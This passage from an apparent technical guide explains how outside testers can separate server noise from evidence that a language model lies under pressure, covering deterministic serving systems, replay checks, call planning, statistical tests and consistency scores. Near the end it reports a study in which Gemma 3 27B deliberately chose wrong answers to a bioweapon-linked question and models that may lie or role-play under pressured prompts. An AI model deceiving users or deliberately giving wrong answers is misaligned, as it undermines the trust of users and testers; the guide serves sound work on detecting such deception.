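Batch size is only one of the things that vary on a server. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines determinism by the system's output. A system is deterministic if two requests with the same prompt, model, deployment and initial sampler state always get bit-identical logits at every position that both answers reach. If one answer stops earlier, it must match the beginning of the other exactly.

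They tested vLLM and SGLang against this definition by changing the batch, splitting prompts into different parts and reusing cached text. They also compared the logits computed while generating an answer with those computed when the same answer was part of the prompt. On Llama 3.1 8B, both vLLM configurations and one of the two SGLang configurations passed every test. The other SGLang configuration matched on only 3 of 384 comparisons between generated and prompted answers. On Gemma 3 4B, every deterministic mode failed some comparisons of each kind.

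| Serving mode, Gemma 3 4B | Attention kernel | Different batches (of 296) | Split prompts (of 90) | Writing and reading (of 384) | Cached text (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | FlashAttention 3 | 70 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | FlashAttention 3 | 193 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | Triton | 242 | 0 | 192 | 13 |
| SGLang, default | FlashAttention 3 | 81 | 42 | 5 | 2 |
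| SGLang, deterministic | FlashAttention 3 | 206 | 70 | 5 | 10 |
| SGLang, deterministic | Triton | 256 | 70 | 3 | 9 |
| Vosti | Triton | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |

Some of the failures arise because Gemma 3 has layers that attend only to a window of recent tokens. FlashAttention 3 uses a length limit for the whole batch to determine whether to apply that window. The result also changes how it groups the numbers, so one customer's long document can alter the logits of another customer in the same batch.

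Qin and colleagues don't think these mismatches are necessarily bugs. vLLM's list of tested models includes Gemma 2 but not Gemma 3, and Xin and colleagues found that both built-in modes were batch-invariant on Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The mismatches are also differences in logits, and most would probably not change the chosen token. But switching on a deterministic mode may not be enough to make a provider's system deterministic.

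Differences between the logits a model computes when writing text and when reading it can affect detectors that ask follow-up questions after a suspected lie. When the tester asks a follow-up question, the server may still have the internal results it computed while writing the suspected lie, or it may have discarded them and need to read the text again. If the logits differ between these two cases, the answer can depend on how long the tester waited.

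Vosti, Qin and colleagues' serving system, chooses all its kernels before it starts and reuses cached text only after checking that every token matches. They proved much of the design correct with automated proof tools, and Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It generates tokens 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic mode. So far it runs only on a single GPU, which is too small for the largest hosted models.

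### Who offers it?

No large provider appears to sell an endpoint that guarantees bit-identical answers. Cohere's statement about temperature zero comes closest, and the other large providers offer at most a best effort to reproduce outputs.

DeepSeek seems to have most of the necessary technology. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on its model family, describes batch-invariant kernels for both training and serving, with minimal loss of speed. The reasons it gives are debugging, stability analysis and consistent behaviour after training, none of which requires DeepSeek to guarantee batch invariance to its customers.

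Eigen Labs makes repeatability part of its product. According to *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026), the operator runs each request on a fixed type of GPU, signs the request and response, and publishes them in encrypted form. For a limited time, anyone can demand that an independent machine run the request again. If the new answer differs by even one byte, the operator has broken the rules.

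Providers might not need special kernels to make an answer repeatable later. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports tests in which ordinary serving software gave bit-identical results whenever the GPU type, software, number format, division of work among GPUs and batch size all matched. The exceptions involved a kernel for compressed weights that adds numbers in whatever order the GPU cores finish. Of the conditions that must match, only the batch size normally changes while a server is running, so a provider could run at full speed, record the batch size at each step and let an auditor reproduce the answer afterwards. But the auditor would need the model's weights, which a customer of a closed model doesn't have.

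### What a lie tester gains

Suppose the provider in the contract example offered deterministic inference. At temperature zero, the noise floor would then be zero, so a single contradiction between the neutral and pressured answers would show that the change in prompt caused it, as long as the deployment had stayed the same. With a fixed seed, this would also hold at higher temperatures, although the contradiction might occur only with that seed.

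Batch-invariant inference would help reasoning models most. Fixing the seed alone barely makes their outputs more repeatable, but if the logits also stay identical between runs, the whole chain of reasoning repeats.

A tester could also find out which sentences in a pressured prompt affect the answer by removing them one at a time. For a ten-sentence prompt, that takes eleven calls, including one with the full prompt. On a noisy server, the tester would have to run each version several times to separate the effect of a missing sentence from chance.

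A tester who uses a second model to judge the answers can get some of this benefit without the provider's help by running an open-weight judge on a batch-invariant server. The judge will then give identical labels to identical answers, unlike the hosted judge in Larsen's study of refusals.

Exact replay would help a tester support an accusation. The tester could save the full request, the settings and the answer, and anyone with access to the same deployment could confirm that the model produces that answer. Without replay, a provider can dismiss a damaging transcript as a rare accident or a forgery.

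Replay would also make model drift easier to detect. One changed answer to a saved request would be enough, whereas the earlier example needed roughly 100 calls on each day.

With batch-invariant inference, long answers are best for detecting an update, even though they are less repeatable on an ordinary server. If an update has a 0.1% chance of changing each token, independently of the others, a one-token answer will change only 0.1% of the time, while a 3,000-token answer will change 95% of the time.

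New GPUs or serving software can make a replay fail, so a failed replay doesn't show that the model has changed. Detent's answers also depend on its tuned settings, so an operator who adjusts them to new traffic could change the text. When OpenAI introduced the seed, it expected to update the numerical configuration of its servers a few times a year, and each update could make saved answers fail to replay. A provider that runs one model on two types of GPU would need to tell the tester which type produced each answer.

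### What determinism leaves unsolved

A deterministic server returns the same output for identical requests with the same seed, or at temperature zero, so sending twenty gives the tester no more information than sending one. To learn how often the model outputs "yes", the tester has to change the seed, which brings sampling noise back.

Identical copies of an answer can even make a detector worse. MASK uses disagreement among the model's neutral answers to filter out questions on which the model is guessing. Suppose an honest model is split 55% to 45% between two answers. At temperature 1, its three neutral answers all agree only about 26% of the time. On a deterministic server at temperature zero, they always agree, so the benchmark would record a guess as a settled belief. If the wording of the pressured prompt then led the model to give the other answer, the benchmark would label that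 answer a lie. MASK's indirect questions would catch only some of these cases.

Harmless rewording can still reverse a near-tie. Suppose a paraphrase shifts the logit gap between "yes" and "no" by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5. If "yes" leads by 0.05, the paraphrase reverses the answer about 46% of the time. If "yes" leads by 2.2, which gives it a 90% probability, the paraphrase almost never does. A paraphrase that reverses the answer will do so on every replay, so an accident of wording may look like a firm contradiction.

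A tester can detect some near-ties on an ordinary server because identical calls at temperature zero sometimes return different outputs. A deterministic server returns the same output every time, so the tester needs log probabilities, or many seeds at a higher temperature, to find out how close the decision was.

Determinism also doesn't show why an answer changed. Rerunning the same prompts reproduces a contradiction exactly, whether the model is lying or doesn't understand the clause, and a lie it tells in every context still produces no contradiction.

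The tester also has to trust that the server computes each answer afresh. A provider could save each answer and return it whenever the same request arrives, perhaps only to save money. If the provider then replaced the model, new questions would go to the replacement, but every replay would still succeed and the tester would not detect the change.

The definition from Qin and colleagues suggests a simple check. The tester can send a prompt with an output limit of 500 tokens, then send it again with a limit of 1,000. On a deterministic server, the first answer must match the beginning of the second. If the provider stores answers by complete request, it will have no stored answer for the second request, so an ordinary server may well produce different text. But a provider could store one long answer per prompt and cut it to length, and the tester would miss this. Independent re-execution of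 the kind Alves and colleagues describe is much harder to fake, but the provider must let someone else run the model.

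## How can an outside tester separate noise from evidence of lying?

No large provider guarantees repeatable answers, so most testers can't remove the noise and have to measure it. They can do this through an ordinary API by sending each prompt many times, randomizing the order of the contexts, and deciding in advance how large a difference will count as evidence.

### Planning the calls

In the contract example, a tester can simply send the neutral question and the pressured sales-assistant prompt 20 times each, using exactly the same text and a fresh conversation every time. Disagreement within each set of 20 answers gives the noise floor. The tester should use a temperature of about 1, or the default if the API allows nothing else, because repeats at temperature zero can all follow the same arithmetic path. If the API accepts a seed, each repeat needs a new one.

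The tester should send the calls for both prompts in random order within a few minutes, rather than all the neutral calls first. A busy or faulty server, or a new version of the model, then affects both contexts about equally. Żatuchin collected the lottery numbers this way, sending 1,200 calls to six models in random order within about three minutes and recording the model name in each response.

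A random order also makes the statistics more trustworthy. If the context has no effect, chance alone decided which answers came from neutral prompts and which from pressured ones, even if answers to calls made close together resemble each other. The tester can therefore shuffle the labels within each burst of calls a few thousand times and count how often the two shuffled groups differ at least as much as the real ones.

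A single burst of calls shows only how the model behaves on one set of servers at one time. Labels from gemini-3.8-flash never changed within a day but did change between days. It is better to spread the calls over several time windows, such as five in a week with four calls per context in each. The tester can also compare the neutral answers across windows to check for an update.

In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) recommend sampling at even intervals over a full week. For almost three months in 2025, they sent a dated version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours and scored each answer from 0 to 1. They attribute about 20% of the variation in the ten-answer averages to daily and weekly rhythms.

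Their figures suggest that most of this is chance. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.260, so averages of ten independent answers should have a variance of 0.260² / 10, or about 0.0068. The reported results imply an actual variance of about 0.0069, so time of day explains almost none of it. They also tested nearly 90 frequencies at the 5% level, so about four would have looked significant by chance, and they found six. Spreading the calls over a week is still a sensible precaution, since it requires no extra calls.

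### Controls without a motive

If the pressured answers differ, the cause may be the role, task or extra text in the pressured prompt rather than the motive. A matched control keeps these and removes only the motive. Here, the tester could keep the sales assistant role and the prompt length but ask for an exact account of what the clause allows. If the control changes the answers as much as the pressured prompt does, the motive probably isn't responsible.

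The tester also needs controls that only reword the question, because harmless rewording can change the answers substantially. In Żatuchin's study, Grok 4.5's most common set of numbers made up 8% of its answers to one request for random numbers and 72% of its answers to another that mentioned a lottery. *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a factual question. A model asked three times whether 3691 is a prime number says no each time, but says yes when asked whether the number's only factors are one and itself. Its answers contradict each other only when the wording changes, and it has no apparent motive to lie.

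The control questions should have about the same noise floor as the questions under test. Huang and Zhang found that pressure has a much larger effect on verdicts that were already unsettled. If the controls are all clear-cut, rewording will barely affect them, and the pressured prompt will look more powerful than it is.

To draw a conclusion about pressure in general rather than about two particular prompts, a tester needs several wordings of both the neutral and the pressured prompt. The test can then treat each wording's rate of "yes" as a single result. Its *p-value* is the chance of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the context had no effect. With three wordings of each prompt, there are 20 ways to divide the six rates into two groups of three. Even if every neutral rate is higher than every pressured one, the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 10%. Reaching the usual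 5% threshold therefore requires at least four wordings of each, which can give a p-value as low as 2/70 (2.9%). With five, the minimum is 2/252 (0.8%).

### Scoring and thresholds

The score should depend on the model's answer, not its wording. For a yes-or-no question, the tester can let the model reply freely but ask it to end with a line that contains only "yes", "no" or "unclear". Ordinary code can read that line, which avoids the noise a judge model would add. This format still lets the model evade the question.

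If the tester varies the wording of a question, the scoring also has to allow for versions that reverse the meaning of "yes" and "no". In SAC3, Zhang and colleagues handle this by comparing question-answer pairs.

Before the first call, the tester should write down the number of calls, the scoring rule, the treatment of refusals and failed calls, and the threshold. Otherwise the tester can easily keep collecting answers until a difference appears. A tester who checks the results at five evenly spaced points and stops as soon as one check passes the 5% threshold will wrongly find a difference about 14% of the time.

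### A worked test

Suppose the tester makes 20 calls in each context. The model answers "yes" 18 times in context A, the neutral question, and 11 times in context B, the pressured question.

Pairing each of the 20 neutral answers with each of the 20 pressured ones gives 400 pairs. Of these, 18 × 9 + 2 × 11 = 184 disagree, meaning one answer is "yes" and the other is "no". Within each context, the 20 answers form 190 pairs.

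| Pairs | Disagreeing | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with B | 184 | 400 | 0.460 |
| A with A | 36 | 190 | 0.189 |
| B with B | 99 | 190 | 0.521 |

The noise floor is the average of the last two rates, 0.355. Subtracting it from the disagreement across contexts gives

excess = 0.460 − 0.355 = 0.105

More than three-quarters of the disagreement between the two contexts is therefore background.

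The excess estimates the signal, (a − b)². Squaring the difference between the observed rates would give (0.90 − 0.55)² = 0.1225, but this method overestimates the signal on average because chance differences also become positive when squared. Counting pairs of separate calls corrects for this. The corrected estimate can be negative, and would be −0.009 if both contexts gave 18 "yes" answers. A tester who averages over many questions should keep the negative values, because dropping them would again bias the average upward.

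Fisher's exact test shows whether chance could explain the difference. It takes the 29 "yes" and 11 "no" answers as given and calculates how often a random division into two groups of 20 would be this uneven. The probability that context A gets two or fewer of the "no" answers is

[C(20,0) × C(20,11) + C(20,1) × C(20,10) + C(20,2) × C(20,9)] / C(40,11) ≈ 0.0155

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. An equally uneven split in the other direction is just as likely, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.03. If this were the only question the tester had planned to ask, the result would pass the 5% threshold.

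This result is much weaker evidence if it is the most striking of 20 questions. Even if the context had no effect on any of them, the chance of at least one p-value this low could be as high as 47%. The standard Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of questions, and the p-value here is well above the corrected threshold of 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025. With 18 "yes" answers in context A, context B would have needed eight or fewer to meet that threshold.

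The tester could then repeat this question with new calls. The new test needs no correction for the other 19 questions, as long as it excludes the original 40 answers.

The tester can also average the excess over all 20 questions, which is better for detecting a small effect that appears throughout. Suppose pressure lowers the rate of "yes" from 90% to 70% on every question. The average excess will be about 0.04. If the rate stayed at 90% in both contexts, chance would typically move the average by only about 0.003. The 800 calls could therefore show clearly that pressure affects the model, even if no single question passed the corrected threshold.

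### How many calls are enough?

The number of calls depends mainly on the size of the difference the tester wants to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from a to b at the 5% level, the tester needs about

n = [1.96 √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² / (a − b)²

calls in each context, where m is the average of a and b. For rates of 90% and 70%, this gives 62. Fisher's test is more cautious and needs about 72. With a Bonferroni correction for 20 questions, 3.02 replaces 1.96 in the formula.

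| Change in the rate of "yes" | Calls per context, one question | Calls per context, each of 20 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 30% | 10 | 19 |
| 90% to 70% | 62 | 118 |
| 90% to 80% | 199 | 380 |
| 60% to 50% | 388 | 738 |

The formula is rough for the smallest numbers. To detect a change from 90% to 70% on any of 20 questions, the tester would need 20 × 2 × 118 = 4,720 calls, before controls. The tester could make fewer calls by screening all the questions with 20 calls per context and then repeating only the most promising ones, but the screening round will miss some real effects of this size.

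### Splitting the variation by source

Repeating the same prompt reduces the noise from random sampling, but it doesn't make one wording or one time window more representative. To decide how to divide calls among repeats, wordings and time windows, the tester can estimate how much sampling, wording and timing each contribute to the variance in the answers (their *variance components*).

Suppose a pilot asks the neutral question in five wordings, 20 times each, with the calls for each wording spread over the same time windows. The model answers "yes" 19, 18, 17, 14 and 12 times. The five rates have a variance of 0.0213, but part of that is due to chance. The answers within a wording have an average variance of about 0.151, which contributes 0.151 / 20 = 0.0075 to the variance of the rates. The remaining 0.0137 comes from the wording, so a typical rewording moves the rate by about 12 percentage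 points (the square root of 0.0137).

The tester can estimate the variance between time windows in the same way. If wording and time act separately, the variance of the overall rate is

wording variance / V + window variance / W + repeat variance / n

where V is the number of wordings, W the number of windows and n the total number of calls. The table uses the pilot's results and assumes that a typical change of window moves the rate by 5 points.

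| Wordings | Windows | Repeats per wording and window | Total calls | Standard error of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60 | 60 | 14 points |
| 1 | 1 | 600 | 600 | 13 points |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 60 | 8 points |
| 20 | 3 | 1 | 60 | 6 points |

Making ten times as many calls with one wording in one window reduces the error by only about a point. A tester who considered only random sampling would report an error of 5 points for each of the 60-call plans, which is far too low for the first plan. When the tester compares two contexts in the same windows, any shift that affects both equally cancels out, so the number of wordings usually matters more than the number of windows.

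*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) develops this approach for model evaluations. The tester runs a small pilot, estimates the components for questions, prompt wording, models and repeats, and uses them to predict the error of other designs. The method doesn't include time windows, but a tester could add them as another component.

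In a test of 141 responses to safety prompts, the choice of judge model accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. Using three prompts and three judges without repeats reduced the standard error by 49%, with nine times as many judge calls. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats reduced it by only another 5%, with 120 times as many calls. Because the choice of judge affects the score so much, a tester has good reason to avoid a judge when code can read the answer.

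Those results don't justify skipping repeats when testing for lies, because Messing was estimating an average over many questions, where random variation in individual answers largely cancels out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes variation due to the choice of questions from variation in the answers to one question, and notes that averaging repeats reduces only the second. Someone asking about a single contract clause has no other questions to average over, so repeats matter much more.

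The shares of variance also depend on what researchers measure. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), the prompt explained 36% of the variance in how original the answers were, but only 4% in how many ideas they contained.

A correction to another study shows how fragile such estimates can be. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (Żatuchin, 2026) analysed 12,933 answers about companies in eight languages. The language of the question accounted for 26% of the variance in an automated sentiment score, but only 5% when the English answers were excluded. The remaining variance is not a clean measure of repeat noise, because it includes any effects that depend on a combination of factors. The corrected paper drops an earlier recommendation on how to divide calls among repeats, prompts, providers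 and languages. A tester should therefore run a pilot on the actual questions rather than borrow percentages from another study.

### Estimating entropy from a few answers

For questions with many possible answers, such as which clause lets the supplier raise the price, a tester can also use semantic entropy to measure how much the answers vary within one context. Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning, and the usual way to estimate it is from the share of answers in each group. This estimate tends to be too low when the tester has collected only a few answers. If three calls return the same answer, the estimate is exactly zero, although three matching answers are weak evidence that a fourth will match.

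Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, use a Bayesian estimate instead. It starts with a belief about how likely each meaning is, updates that belief with the observed counts, and averages the entropy over all the distributions that remain plausible. If there are K possible meanings and meaning j has appeared c_j times in N answers, the estimate is

expected entropy = ψ(N + Kα + 1) − Σ_j [(c_j + α) / (N + Kα)] × ψ(c_j + α + 1)

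Here ψ is the digamma function, a standard function available in statistical software, and α sets the strength of the starting belief. With two possible meanings and α = 1, the estimates are:

| Answers | Usual entropy | Bayesian estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 the same | 0 | 0.42 |
| 2 against 1 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 10 the same | 0 | 0.25 |
| 20 the same | 0 | 0.17 |

The maximum for two meanings is 0.69. With only a few answers, the estimate depends heavily on α, so the tester should also choose α in advance.

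The full method also handles an unknown number of meanings and keeps sampling until the estimate is precise enough, so difficult questions get more calls. Ciosek and colleagues report that it needs 59% as many samples as the original method to detect hallucinations equally well. That version also uses the probability of each complete answer, which they describe as key to good results, but many recent APIs don't return these probabilities. A tester with only text can use the formula above but may not get the same reduction in samples.

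Entropy can help measure the noise floor, but it can't replace the comparison between contexts. A model that answers "yes" 90% of the time when asked neutrally and "no" 90% of the time under pressure has the same entropy in both contexts, even though its usual answer has reversed. For measuring the noise floor, the share of answer pairs that disagree is simpler than entropy and is unbiased even with few answers.

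### Comparing whole distributions

*Is This Your Final Answer?*, an August 2026 study, uses a credibility measure called C3 (not the sandbagging detector C³) that is similar to the excess in the worked test. C3 compares answers to a question with and without an irrelevant opening sentence, all at temperature 1. For example, one sentence added before a question about a singer's 2019 EP says that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career. The estimates settled after about 20 answers to each version of the question, and the researchers collected 30 to be safe.

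The main version of the score is

C3 = 1 − ½ × MMD²

where MMD² is the maximum mean discrepancy used in swap tests. If two answers can only match or differ, ½ × MMD² is the excess, with the same-context baseline already subtracted, so the worked test would have a C3 of 1 − 0.105 = 0.895. The simpler version, which leaves the baseline in, would give 1 − 0.460 = 0.540.

The study tested 16 models on six benchmarks, and another ten on the statistics questions alone. The table shows how well two scores identified the questions a model usually answered correctly. The first is agreement among repeated answers to one unchanged prompt, and the second is the main version of C3.

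| Benchmark | Task | AUROC, same-prompt agreement | AUROC, C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | Arithmetic word problems | 0.861 | 0.917 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday reasoning | 0.643 | 0.722 |
| HumanEval | Writing code | 0.812 | 0.847 |
| SimpleQA Verified | Short factual questions | 0.792 | 0.823 |
| MMLU High School Statistics | Exam questions | 0.577 | 0.597 |
| FActScore | Biographies | 0.858 | 0.873 |

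C3 did better on every benchmark, although same-prompt agreement alone came close on several. The models had no particular reason to lie in these tests, but their answers still tended to shift more between contexts on questions they got wrong. Honest ignorance can therefore raise both the excess and the noise floor, so a tester who finds a large excess still needs the matched controls to rule out ignorance.

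The baseline for the altered prompts also includes more than repeat noise, because those 30 answers come from many different opening sentences. Suppose half the sentences make a model always say "yes" and the other half make it always say "no", while its answers to the original prompt are evenly split. Disagreement is then 50% both within each set and between the two sets, so C3 is 1, its highest value, even though every sentence strongly affects the answers. A lie tester should repeat each altered prompt several times and compare each prompt's answers separately with those to the original.

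### What the design cannot fix

Even a well-controlled test shows only that the context changes the answer, not that the model knew the truth when it gave the false one. For example, if 20 neutral calls to Gemini all returned "Gemini" and 20 calls with the system prompt that tells it it is Qwen all returned "Qwen", the noise floor would be zero and the p-value about one in 70 billion. Yet neither answer would be a lie if, as Smith and colleagues think, the prompt changes the model's belief.

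Role-play can produce the same pattern, and follow-up questions may help identify it. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it could stop role-playing and asked about its identity, it almost always dropped the characters from the MASK prompts. Getting it to stop claiming to be Qwen was much harder. They also asked several models whether the MASK prompts resembled real use, and the larger, newer models mostly answered no. Their answers don't prove that a model regards a prompt as fiction while responding to it, because the question itself may raise the suspicion.

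Reading the full replies behind any large difference also helps. Smith and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B a multiple-choice question about viruses, told it that a correct answer would help the user build a biological weapon, and asked for a single letter. It often chose a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A tester who scored only the letters would find a strong context effect but miss that the model had told the user what it was doing.

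Follow-up questions are least reliable for the most important task, which is telling whether a false answer was a lie. If the model drops the answer when the tester ends the scenario, it may have been lying or playing a role. If it repeats the answer, it may believe it or may still be lying.
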